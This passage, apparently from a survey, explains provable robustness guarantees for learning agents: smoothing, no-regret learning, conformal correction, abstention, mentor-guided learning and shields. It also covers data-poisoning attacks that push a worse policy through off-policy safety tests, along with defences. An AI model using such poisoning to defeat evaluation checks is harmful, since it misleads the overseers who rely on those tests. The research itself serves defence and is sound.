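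Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) solved this problem in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation, and the attacker's alterations over the whole episode, taken as one vector, can have Euclidean length at most B. They extended the Neyman–Pearson lemma to adaptive attackers and showed that the same formula holds, where p is now the probability that an unattacked episode goes well.

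To see why, we can work backwards from the last step, where the image proof applies directly. At any earlier step, the attacker chooses an alteration before it sees that step's noise, and this choice fixes how much budget remains. In the bound, one extra Gaussian variable, shifted by the remaining budget, can stand in for all the later steps. The current alteration and this later shift combine into a single fixed shift whose length is the budget available at the current step. The image proof applies to that shift, and repeating the argument back to the first step gives the formula. An adaptive attacker may do more damage than a fixed one to a particular policy, but it can't push the success rate below the same bound.

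Suppose the warehouse robot completes 3,000 noisy test deliveries without an accident, which supports p = 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. The accident rate is then certified to be at most 1.8 percent for an attacker with B = σ, 14 percent for B = 2σ and 46 percent for B = 3σ. The budget covers the whole episode, so an attacker with B = σ who alters 100 observations equally can change each by only a tenth of σ. More noise would raise the tolerated budget, but the robot has to work with that noise in its observations.

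In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) certify both single decisions and total reward. One of their methods averages the network's estimate of each action's value over many noisy copies of the observation, and calculates how large an alteration must be before the preferred action changes. Another method bounds the total reward by following every action that an attacker could induce at each step and finding the worst resulting trajectory. This covers adaptive attackers because the search includes all their options, but it needs a deterministic environment, and the number of trajectories can grow exponentially. An attacker who can switch between two actions at 20 steps can produce about a million trajectories. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained agents specifically to have large certified limits, and reported up to twice the certified return of earlier methods.

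In most deployments, nobody can verify the limit on alterations. Euclidean length suits the proof but doesn't measure how easy an alteration is for an attacker. On an 84-by-84-pixel greyscale camera image with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 1/255 gives an alteration of length 0.33. A sticker that turns a 10-by-10 patch from white to black gives one of length 10 but covers only 1.4 percent of the image. An attacker who controls the connection to the camera can replace the whole image. Independent sensors can help, because a large disagreement between them reveals tampering, which limits how far an attacker can alter one sensor's readings unnoticed. The certificate also takes p from test episodes, which have to be i.i.d. and, apart from the attack, representative of use.

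### A limit on how precisely the attacker can aim

The attacker kept the learner guessing about the tipping weight by sending loads from an ever narrower range. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) studies an attacker who cannot choose cases so precisely. In each round, the attacker chooses a distribution based on everything that has happened so far, and the case is drawn at random from it. The distribution must be β-smooth, meaning it gives no set of cases more than 1/β times the probability that a fixed base distribution gives it. With β = 1, the cases are i.i.d. draws from the base distribution, and as β approaches zero, the attacker becomes unrestricted.

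If the base distribution is uniform between 0 and 100 kilograms and β is 0.01, the attacker must spread each choice over at least 1 kilogram. The attacker's strategy of halving the range works for the first six or seven rounds. After that, the interval that could contain the tipping weight is narrower than a kilogram, so some loads fall outside it. Once the agent knows the tipping weight to within a gram, at most one load in a thousand can land in the interval.

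The proof treats the attacker's cases as part of a larger i.i.d. sample. Each round has k hypothetical draws from the base distribution, and each draw is accepted with a probability proportional to how strongly the attacker's distribution favours it. An accepted draw has exactly the attacker's distribution, and the chance that none of the k is accepted is (1−β)ᵏ. For β = 0.01 and a million rounds, about 1,850 draws per round are enough to include the attacker's whole sequence with 99 percent probability. A learner that handles the larger sample therefore also handles the attacker's cases within it.

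For a class of rules with VC dimension d, Haghtalab and colleagues obtain regret of order √(T·d·ln(1/β)), up to further logarithms. The bound no longer depends on the Littlestone dimension, which is infinite for thresholds. With d = 1, β = 0.01 and a million rounds, the average regret is about 0.2 percent per round. The bound weakens slowly as β shrinks and the attacker can target inputs more precisely. At β = 0.000001, the average regret is still about 0.4 percent. These results concern prediction tasks in which the agent's answers don't affect a physical state, so they don't transfer directly to an MDP.

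This bound requires the learner to know the base distribution. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Blanchard, 2025) removes that requirement, with regret of order √(T·d/β). In the same example, the average regret per round rises to 1 percent, and the bound is useless when β is one in a million.

The guarantee is much weaker for a policy that has stopped learning. By the definition of smoothness, an error rate of ε under the base distribution can rise to ε/β under attack. The robot's tested bound of 0.1 percent becomes 10 percent for β = 0.01 and 100 percent for β = 0.001, at which point the robot could err every time.

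Smoothness rules out the test set attack, because an attacker who sends the same load every time puts all the probability on one point. Exact repeats in the log are therefore evidence that the limit has failed, but their absence doesn't show that it holds, because an attacker may be sending slightly different cases from a very narrow range.

In some tasks, the operator can enforce this limit without knowing anything about the attacker. If the operator adds a random ballast between 0 and 1 kilogram to every load, the attacker can't control the total weight more precisely than that, and β is about 0.01 by construction. The operator then only has to verify that the ballast is random and that the attacker can't predict or remove it. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent, because users can send the same prompt as often as they like, and randomly changing the prompt's words may change the question.

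## Proofs that hold against any attacker, and their conditions

When nobody can verify a limit on the attacker, a developer may want a theorem that holds for every sequence of cases, whoever chose them. Several such theorems exist, but they replace the i.i.d. assumption with other conditions, such as secret random choices, permission to refuse, a trustworthy supervisor or a correct model of the environment. Their guarantees also tend to be weaker than i.i.d. guarantees.

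### Playing for the worst case

Suppose a saboteur can wet the floor of one of two warehouse aisles each night, and a robot has to choose an aisle without knowing which is wet. On a wet floor, the robot has an accident 30 percent of the time in the north aisle and 10 percent of the time in the south aisle. It never has an accident on a dry floor. If the robot goes north with probability p, its accident rate is 0.3p when the north aisle is wet and 0.1(1−p) when the south aisle is wet. Both rates are 7.5 percent at p = 1/4. A robot that goes north with probability 1/4 therefore has an accident rate of at most 7.5 percent against any saboteur, even one who knows p and has watched the robot for years.

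This is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The robot's policy is its half of an equilibrium, and 7.5 percent is the value of the game. In any finite game of this kind, an equilibrium policy guarantees an expected result no worse than the value against every opponent, with no assumption about how opponents are distributed. The guarantee assumes that the payoffs are right and that the opponent can't foresee the robot's random choice. It doesn't extend to games with three or more players, where an equilibrium policy may protect a player only if the others also follow their equilibrium policies.

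An ordinary test can favour the wrong policy. A robot that always goes south has an accident rate of 5 percent when the saboteur picks the aisle by tossing a coin. That looks better than 7.5 percent, but the rate rises to 10 percent once the saboteur notices that the robot always goes south.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training finds the equilibrium. AISI notes that safety proofs about an equilibrium apply only if training converges sufficiently, and asks whether learning theory could detect when it hasn't. If the robot's training stops at p = 1/2, its worst-case accident rate is 15 percent, twice the value of the game. Self-play has left even very strong Go programs far from equilibrium. Even at equilibrium, the robot may still have an accident on 7.5 percent of nights, which may be too many to keep the warehouse open.

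### Learning against any sequence

The robot needs the accident rates to calculate p. Hedge, an algorithm due to Freund and Schapire, can do nearly as well by learning from results. It chooses repeatedly among N options, which could be routes or whole policies. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) sets out the steps:

1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an option at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
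3. Observe the loss of every option, here between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply each option's weight by e^(−η·loss), where η is a fixed learning rate, and repeat.

With η = √(8 ln N / T), the expected regret over T rounds against the best fixed option is at most

√((T/2) ln N),

as *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) states. For 100 options and 10,000 rounds the bound is about 152, or 1.5 percent per round.

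The proof follows the total weight. If the best option's losses add up to L*, its final weight is e^(−ηL*), and the total is at least that. Each round also multiplies the total by at most e^(−ηp + η²/8), where p is the algorithm's expected loss in that round. This step uses the lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality, but applies it to the algorithm's own random draw, so the data need not be random at all. The total starts at N. If L is the algorithm's expected total loss, then

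e^(−ηL*) ≤ N·e^(−ηL + η²T/8), so L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and the chosen η makes the right-hand side √((T/2) ln N). A slightly cruder analysis in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a bound twice as large. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) points out that no algorithm can improve on the rate √(T ln N) in the worst case. It also describes a version that achieves this rate without knowing T in advance.

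In the game with two aisles, whatever the saboteur did, one of the aisles would have had an average accident rate of at most 7.5 percent. After 10,000 nights, Hedge's expected average accident rate is therefore at most 8.1 percent. This bound holds only if the robot finds out each morning what would have happened in the aisle it didn't take, and the saboteur commits before the robot draws its random number.

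The bound limits total regret but not when accidents happen. Suppose one route in a hundred is always safe and the other 99 always cause an accident. With the settings above, Hedge has about 76 accidents in 10,000 deliveries, half of what the bound allows, and nearly all of them happen in the first 100 deliveries. Like other bounds on ordinary regret, this one gives no protection when every route is dangerous, and it doesn't limit policy regret.

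### A fixed miss rate, at times the attacker chooses

Robots that work near people often need predictions with a margin of error. For example, a robot might predict where a person will be in one second and keep out of a zone around that point. Conformal prediction uses past errors to make the zone large enough to have contained the person in, say, 90 percent of earlier cases. If the new case and the earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the person will be outside the zone about 10 percent of the time. I.i.d. cases meet this condition, which an attacker generally breaks.

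Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed this assumption with a one-line correction. Let α be the target miss rate, αₜ the rate the method aims for in round t, and errₜ equal to 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. Then

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

With a target of 10 percent and the paper's step size of γ = 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.45 percentage points, which enlarges the zone, and each hit raises αₜ by 0.05 percentage points.

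If αₜ falls below 0, the zone covers everything and can't miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the zone is empty and always misses, so αₜ falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1+γ. Hits and misses move it by fixed amounts, so the count of misses can't stray far from the target either. Starting from α₁, the miss rate over T rounds differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With α₁ = 0.1, this is 181/T. In 10,000 rounds, the robot misses between 819 and 1,181 times on any sequence, provided it learns after each round whether it missed.

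*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it covers only the average over the stream. An attacker can exploit this by first standing exactly where the robot predicts, 1,800 times in a row, which raises αₜ from 0.1 to 1 and shrinks the zone to almost nothing. The attacker can then cause 223 misses in a row before αₜ drops below zero, and the overall miss rate is still 11 percent, well within the bound.

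The bound also doesn't show that the zones are informative. A method could ignore the data, cover the whole floor nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, and still have a miss rate of exactly 10 percent. Gibbs and Candès offer better evidence from forecasts of how much share prices would vary. They examined 12 stocks and showed results for four on which the uncorrected method clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. On those four, the corrected method's miss rate over two-year windows stayed within the range expected from chance, and it did well on the other eight too. This is good evidence that the correction handles abrupt change, but not that it handles an attacker, because nobody was moving those prices to exploit the forecasts.

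### Refusing a whole batch of suspicious cases

The test set attack defeats any fixed classifier that makes mistakes and always answers. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that a learner allowed to refuse can withstand it, even if the attacker knows the classifier and chooses every test input. The learner first receives n correctly labelled training cases, drawn i.i.d. It then sees n test cases, without labels, any of which the attacker may have replaced. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

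1. Train a classifier h on the training cases in the usual way.
2. Search the same class for another classifier that agrees with h on every training case but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test batch, counting only cases not yet refused.
3. If there is one, refuse every case on which the two disagree and go back to step 2. If there isn't, stop and let h answer the rest.

Each round refuses more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the search stops, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the batch. The true rule is a candidate in step 2, so if h made more mistakes than that, the true rule would disagree with it often enough to keep the search going. The algorithm also refuses few honest test cases, because it never refuses a training case and honest test cases come from the same distribution.

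Rejectron needs to see the whole batch because one misread picture looks ordinary by itself, but a thousand near-copies give another classifier many cases on which to disagree with h. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten letters. Their attacker found one misread example of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each, slightly altering one pixel in every copy. SelectiveNet, then a leading method for refusing doubtful inputs one at a time, had an error rate of 0.02 percent on ordinary letters and 77 percent under attack. A simple relative of Rejectron trained a second model to tell training inputs from test inputs and refused those that clearly belonged to the test batch. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and refused few ordinary letters.

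For a class of VC dimension d, the theorem limits both the error rate and the share of honest cases refused to about

√(2d·log₂(2n)/n).

For the rule that loads above some weight tip the robot, d is 1. Both rates are then at most about 5 percent with 10,000 cases of each kind, and at most 0.65 percent with a million. An i.i.d. learner's error falls much faster, roughly as d/n, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a rate of order √(d/n) is unavoidable for some classes.

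The theorem does not limit how many of the attacker's cases the learner refuses, so if the attacker replaces half the batch, the learner may refuse that entire half. The theorem also assumes that some rule in the class is exactly right and stays right. If the best rule errs on 1 percent of cases, no method can guarantee that errors and refusals of cases the attacker did not supply both stay below about 3.5 percent.

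### Refusing one case at a time

A delivery robot has to act on each input as it arrives, so it can't wait for a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) covers inputs that arrive one at a time. In each round, the attacker either inserts any input it likes or lets through a fresh i.i.d. draw. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct answer. It is penalized for each wrong answer and for each abstention on an i.i.d. input, but not for abstaining on an inserted one. The attacker can insert any number of inputs.

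The loads that tip the robot show why abstention helps. The agent knows a range of weights that must contain the tipping point, and an attacker can force it to guess forever by sending loads inside that range. But suppose the agent knows the distribution of honest loads' weights. For a load inside the range, it gives the answer that, if correct, would leave the larger share of honest loads in the range. If that answer is wrong, the share in the range falls by at least half. After 20 mistakes, fewer than one honest load in a million lies in the range, so the agent can then refuse every load inside it. Over a million deliveries, it makes at most 20 mistakes and refuses about one honest load on average.

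Goel and colleagues generalise this to any class of finite VC dimension d. They measure the remaining uncertainty as the probability that a few random honest cases could still be labelled in every possible way. Their learner abstains where this uncertainty is high and predicts where a mistake would teach it a lot. The total number of mistakes and abstentions on honest cases is of order d²·log T and does not depend on the Littlestone dimension.

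Developers rarely know the honest distribution exactly. For a learner that doesn't know it, Goel and colleagues prove a bound of order √(T log T) over T rounds for classes of VC dimension 1. Ignoring constants, this is about 0.4 percent of the rounds when T is a million. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, extended the guarantee to every class of finite VC dimension d, provided that the attacker fixes its insertions in advance. Their method makes about T^(3α) mistakes and d²·T^(1−α) refusals on honest inputs, where the developer chooses α between 0 and 1/3. With α = 1/4, both grow as T^(3/4). But the refusal bound also has a factor of log^(5/3) T, which is about 80 for a million rounds and makes the bound larger than the number of rounds. The result therefore shows that learning is possible in principle, but the bound is of little use in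 a safety case.

Yu and Blanchard also proved that a learner that doesn't know the distribution has to trade mistakes against refusals of honest cases. For some class of VC dimension 1 and every α between 0 and 1, some attacker forces an average of at least T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 refusals of honest cases over T rounds. Over a million rounds, a learner that averages fewer than 500 such refusals must average at least 31 mistakes against some attacker, and one that averages fewer than three mistakes must average at least 5,000 such refusals.

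Adaptive attackers are harder to handle because they can interfere with the learner's estimates as it makes them. Yu and Blanchard prove a guarantee against such attackers for linear classifiers and some other structured classes, but the general case is open. Yu and Blanchard also cover a learner that sees the right answer only when it predicts rather than abstaining. This setting fits the robot better, since it never finds out whether a load it refused would have tipped it over.

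All these results assume that the attacker leaves the correct answers unchanged, so they don't cover a saboteur who falsifies the accident log. They also assume that refusing is harmless. That is true for a robot that can set down its load and call for someone, but may not be for one that is halfway through a turn. Even where refusing is safe, an attacker can stop the work by inserting cases that the agent refuses, because no theorem limits how many of these it refuses. AISI also warns that if an agent abstains on difficult inputs, its responses to them drop out of the data used to train it.

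### Errors that nobody can undo

An agent can't make up for some mistakes later. Suppose the robot comes to two unmarked doors, one leading to the charging room and the other to a stairwell. If it falls down the stairs, it earns nothing from then on. States like the bottom of the stairwell are called traps. As with the two gates at the dock, there is an arrangement of the doors for which a learner with no other information can expect to lose at least half of what it could have earned.

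Ordinary no-regret algorithms learn by trying each option, which is a problem when some mistakes can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes how earlier theorems avoid this problem. Some assume that the agent is regularly reset or can always get back to any state. Others compare the agent only with what a better policy would do from the agent's current position, so a robot that has fallen down the stairs and can't recover isn't penalized for the fall.

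A low average loss isn't enough here either, because an agent that survives each step with probability 99.9 percent has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 steps. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step and compares the product with that of a mentor, a supervisor the agent can ask what to do. The goal is for both the total gap between the two products and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as the number of steps T grows.

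They first proved that this is impossible in general, even if the inputs are i.i.d. For example, the possible inputs might be divided into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own right action, with a wrong action adding a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. If the agent faces a million inputs and asks the mentor about 1,000 of them, each in a different section, it has to guess in the other 9,000 sections. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

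The agent needs some structure that lets it infer the right action without asking the mentor every time. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable online, which means the class has finite Littlestone dimension if the inputs are arbitrary, or finite VC dimension if the attacker's choices are smooth. The agent runs a version of Hedge over the policies in the class and updates the weights only when it has asked. Before it acts, it checks whether the mentor took the same action in an earlier situation within distance ε of the current one. If not, it asks the mentor and does as the mentor does.

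The two parts work together. Hedge limits how often the agent departs from the mentor, and asking limits how much each departure can cost. The second step needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. Then for all situations s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L·(distance between s and s′)

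for some constant L. In other words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as asking again. A mistake can therefore cost at most Lε. If ε is 0.001, L is 1 and the agent makes 32 mistakes, they add at most 3.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

The 2025 sequel by Plaut and colleagues extends this to earning reward in an MDP with traps, infinitely many states and no resets, which they believe nobody had done before. If situations have n dimensions, the bounds on the added risk of catastrophe and on the share of steps where the agent asks a question both shrink as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

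| Dimensions n | Over a million steps | Over a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 32% | 18% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |

A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the theorem would let a robot that works directly from images ask questions at almost every step. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but suggest that examples collected beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions.

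The mentor need not be optimal, but the agent is only guaranteed to be about as safe as the mentor. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe 5 percent of the time, the agent may too. The mentor also has to follow a fixed policy and be available before the agent acts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use an agent in applications where there is no mentor who is almost always safe.

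Similarity is the more exposed assumption because the agent must measure distances between situations perfectly, even though it doesn't have to know L. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. An attacker who makes the stairwell door look like a door the robot has used before will stop it from asking for help. The theorem also requires the mentor's policy to be in the agent's policy class. AISI lists as an open problem finding a regret bound that holds when the environment both contains traps and falls outside the hypothesis class.

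### Filters on the agent's actions

A shield is a filter that checks each action the policy proposes and substitutes a safe one if the proposal could lead to a forbidden state, so it doesn't rely on the agent to recognise danger. According to *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), engineers build classical shields from a formal statement of what must never happen and a model with just enough of the environment's dynamics to rule it out.

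The proof is by induction on the number of steps. It uses a set G of permitted states, each with at least one action whose possible next states all lie in G. The shield allows only such actions, so an agent that starts in G is still in G after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. The argument doesn't use probabilities, so it holds however the cases arise, even if an attacker has poisoned the policy that proposes the actions.

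Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and people walk towards it at no more than 1.5 metres per second. The robot needs one second to stop and covers 1 metre in that time, while a person covers at most 1.5 metres. Ignoring reaction delays, a shield that makes the robot brake before the gap falls below 2.5 metres prevents it from hitting anyone while it is moving.

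An attacker who oils the floor makes the model wrong. If the robot can then brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs four seconds and 4 metres to stop, and a person covers 6 metres in that time. The safe gap is now 10 metres, but the shield still allows 2.5. The developer could have assumed an oily floor from the start, but the robot would then stop whenever someone was within 10 metres, and in a busy warehouse it might hardly move.

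An attack on the sensors leaves the model correct but feeds it the wrong state. If the attacker adds 2 metres to every distance reading, the robot starts to brake when the real gap is half a metre. A developer who can show that no attack shifts the reading by more than 0.5 metres can raise the braking threshold from 2.5 to 3 metres, and the proof holds again. Without such a limit, no threshold is enough. The shield must also be the last step before the motors, because an attacker who can alter commands after the check can bypass it.

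Developers often lack a reliable model of the environment. Goodall and Belardinelli's framework, RECREG, trains a second policy whose only goal is to minimise the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. At each step, the shield estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then handing control to this backup policy. If the risk is below that step's allowance, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the backup policy acts. The allowances add up to at most the total risk the developer accepts, so a limit of 1 percent over 1,000 steps, split evenly, gives each step 0.001 percent. The backup policy must also meet the overall limit from every starting state.

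The strength of RECREG's guarantee depends on what the developer knows. If the developer knows the transition law exactly, the agent meets the limit from the first step of training. If RECREG estimates the law from data, the guarantee is statistical. RECREG can also learn the risk estimates directly, without a model, but then the only proven guarantee is that the estimates converge to the right values. Goodall and Belardinelli report that RECREG had fewer safety violations than comparable methods in experiments with neural networks and a learned model, but there the guarantee depends on the model being well calibrated.

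Learning the shield's model from data brings back the assumption that the classical shield avoided, because the recorded transitions must follow the same probabilities that will apply in use. A robust policy built from data has the same requirement. Keeping the permitted risk small also takes a lot of data. By the 3/n rule, supporting a risk of 0.001 percent for a single action would take 300,000 direct trials in a row without a failure. If an attacker makes a dangerous action look safe in the records, the shield will allow it, so the attacker doesn't need to fool the policy.

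## Simulations with corrupted training and test data

New policies often have to be evaluated using records of past episodes instead of live tests. A hospital can't safely let an untested program set insulin doses, but it can record how patients do under the current policy and use those records to estimate how they would do under a new one. An attacker who can add to the records may then be able to make a worse policy look better. Ozisik and Thomas (2020) simulated this attack in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* and found that adding one false episode to 1,500 real ones could be enough.

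They studied Seldonian algorithms, which promise that the policy they return is very probably no worse than the old one:

Pr( J(a(D)) ≥ J(π_b) ) ≥ 1−δ.

Here π_b is the old policy, J is a policy's expected total reward per episode, D is the recorded data and a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns. An algorithm that always returned the old policy would satisfy this guarantee, so a useful one must also find improvements. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that conformal methods give a different guarantee, which limits only the expected loss.

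Seldonian algorithms do well on clean data. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) tested an early one on a simulated diabetic patient, adult #003. In the trials, the algorithm never returned a change that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, while a standard algorithm was not safe to use on this patient. The drawback was a slight delay before it began to recommend changes. Ozisik and Thomas attacked the method on data from the same simulated patient.

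### Testing a new policy on old episodes

Importance sampling corrects for the data having come from the old policy. If the old policy sends the warehouse robot north in 20 percent of deliveries and the new one would do so in 60 percent, each recorded northern delivery counts three times. Southern deliveries, which would fall from 80 to 40 percent, count half. In an episode with several decisions, the weight is the product of each decision's ratio. An action that the new policy takes twice as often therefore gives a weight of 2 if it occurs once and 1,024 if it occurs ten times. The expected weight of a genuine episode is 1.

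Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each episode's return, on a scale from 0 to 1, by its weight and averages the results. Weighted importance sampling first divides every weight by the average weight in the data, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. The weighted method is slightly biased but works better in practice and needs less data.

The safety test then subtracts a margin for bad luck, using Hoeffding's inequality:

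L = X̄ − b·√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

X̄ is the average weighted return over n episodes. Ozisik and Thomas set b to the largest possible weight for the ordinary method and to 1 for the weighted method. The new policy passes if L is at least J(π_b).

The margin is valid only if the n episodes are independent and all come from the old policy acting in the real task. Weighted importance sampling violates independence even on clean data, because every weight depends on all the others through the average. Ozisik and Thomas therefore call its guarantees "quasi" guarantees. An attacker who chooses new episodes after reading the old ones violates both conditions.

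### One false episode in 1,500

The simulated attacker wants a worse policy to pass the test, and knows both policies, the data and every detail of the test. It can add k invented episodes, including ones that could not occur in the real task. L rises with both the weight and the return of an added episode, so the best attack is to add k copies of one episode with the largest possible weight and a return of 1.

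Ozisik and Thomas tested this on two tasks. In the first, an agent crosses a 3-by-3 grid from one corner to the opposite corner and earns more the sooner it arrives. They estimated the true return of each policy by averaging 10,000 runs, which gave 0.797 for the old policy and 0.728 for the new one. The second task used a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The policy chooses two settings of the calculator that determines the insulin dose before a meal, and the reward falls as blood sugar moves away from its ideal level. The old policy's return was 0.218 and the new policy's was 0.145.

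The simulations included 750 trials for each number of false episodes, and each trial used 1,500 genuine episodes. In both tasks, one false episode was enough to defeat the test with weighted importance sampling, and 49, or 3.2 percent of the enlarged dataset, were enough with ordinary importance sampling. The test almost never passed the worse policy below these numbers and almost always did above them.

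A short calculation shows why one can suffice. With δ = 0.05, the margin for the weighted method is about 0.032, so the estimate in the grid-world has to reach 0.829. The 1,500 genuine episodes have a total weight of about 1,500, and their weighted returns add up to about 1,092. A false episode of weight w and return 1 changes the estimate to

(1,092 + w) / (1,500 + w).

This reaches 0.829 when w is about 900. If the new policy takes an action twice as often as the old one, and an episode repeats that action ten times, the weight is 1,024 and the estimate is 0.838. In the diabetes task, a weight of about 210 is enough. The test bases its margin on the number of episodes, even though one episode can supply 40 percent of the weight.

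With ordinary importance sampling, the margin and the effect of each false episode are both proportional to the largest possible weight, so that weight almost cancels out. The attack succeeds once k/(n+k), the false share of the data, exceeds √(ln(1/δ)/(2(n+k))). For n = 1,500 and δ = 0.05, the smallest such k is 49, which explains why both tasks gave the same number. The attack needs a smaller share of false episodes when the dataset is larger. With 150,000 genuine episodes, about 475 false ones, or 0.3 percent, would be enough.

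The ordinary method resists a single false episode because it hardly ever approves any policy, so it isn't really the safer choice. If the largest weight is 1,024, its margin with 1,500 episodes is 32, while returns range only from 0 to 1. It would need about 320 million episodes to approve a policy that was 0.07 better than the old one.

### α-security and Panacea

Ozisik and Thomas measure a test's resistance by how far the developer would have to raise the bar to make up for the attack. A test is α-secure against k false episodes if, whatever the attacker adds, a worse policy has a probability below δ of reaching J(π_b) + α. A smaller α means a more secure test. The smallest valid α depends on an unknown distribution, so they calculate an upper limit for it. For the ordinary method, with largest weight w_max, this limit is

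w_max · [ √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) − √(ln(1/δ)/(2(n+k))) + k/(n+k) ].

With w_max = 1,024 and 1,500 genuine episodes, α is 0.69 for one false episode and 33 for 49 false episodes. For the weighted method, α is close to 1 even with one false episode if genuine weights can be near zero. Since returns lie between 0 and 1, an α of 1 means that the attacker might make the worst possible policy look like the best.

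Their defence, Panacea, caps every weight at a value c. The developer chooses α and supplies an upper limit on k, and Panacea calculates c from them. For the ordinary method, c is α divided by the expression in square brackets. With 49 false episodes and α = 0.1, the cap is 3.1. The attacker's best strategy stays the same even if the attacker knows about the cap.

The table gives the number of false episodes that got the worse policy through. Panacea was told the true number each time.

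| Test | Grid-world | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no cap | 49 | 49 |
| Ordinary, α = 5 | 50 | 49 |
| Ordinary, α = 1 | 55 | 53 |
| Ordinary, α = 0.5 | 68 | 59 |
| Ordinary, α = 0.1 | none sufficed | none sufficed |
| Weighted, no cap | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted, α = 1 | none sufficed | 1 |
| Weighted, α = 0.5 | none sufficed | 65 |
| Weighted, α = 0.01 | none sufficed | 65 |

In the last row, 65 false episodes got the new diabetes policy through the test. This is odd, because the policy is 0.073 worse than the old one and the attacker's gain was limited to 0.01. A likely reason is that a very low cap makes all the weights equal, so the estimate becomes the average recorded return, which measures the old policy instead of the new one. The attacker then only has to overcome the margin. By that calculation, about 62 false episodes are enough in the diabetes task and about 250 in the grid-world,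 where the simulations tried fewer.

Panacea also depends on the developer's limit for k. If the developer allows for 10 false episodes with α = 0.1, the ordinary method's cap is 14.9. An attacker who adds 49 false episodes can then raise L by 0.48, nearly five times the promised 0.1. Setting a high limit for k as a precaution lowers the cap, so the algorithm keeps the old policy more often. Ozisik and Thomas suggest taking k from the known error rates of the software that processes the data. Those rates are reasonable for accidental errors, but an attacker can add more false episodes than they predict.

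### Small changes to real records

A later attack alters genuine records instead of inventing new ones. Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, tested it on five ways of estimating a policy's value from another policy's data. The attacker can make only small changes to a limited share of the recorded steps. It calculates how quickly the estimate would move if each record changed, then alters the most influential records. This avoids trying every possible subset of records, which would take far too long.

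Changing 3 to 5 percent of the recorded states produced errors of more than 340 percent in a simulated HIV treatment task and more than 100 percent in a standard control problem, driving a car up a hill. The attack can work by distorting the estimate of the old policy, which an evaluator often has to make from the same data. If altered records make an action look rarer than it was under the old policy, every episode containing that action gets too much weight.

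Lobo and colleagues found weighted importance sampling to be among the more robust methods, although a single episode defeated it in the study by Ozisik and Thomas. The two results are compatible because the attacker in the Lobo study could make only small changes, and so couldn't insert an episode that outweighed most of the data. Lobo and colleagues also measured the error in the estimate, not whether a worse policy would pass a high-confidence test. Hoeffding's margin wouldn't cover errors caused by corrupted data, though, because it allows only for chance in the sampling.

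### From a simulator to a hospital's records

Researchers can run both policies thousands of times in a simulator and see that the test gave the wrong answer, whereas a hospital has only its records. The simulations show how much damage a given number of false records can do, but not how many false records a hospital has or how hard it would be for someone to add them.

Ozisik and Thomas compare 49 episodes to a morning's data from an insulin pump with the wrong settings. The amounts of data are comparable, but such a pump wouldn't produce 49 copies of the most damaging episode possible, each with a perfect outcome. In the reviews NeurIPS published under the title *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), one referee objected that nobody could tell how much worse this attack was than realistic errors. Another doubted that developers in every field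 could find a realistic limit on k.

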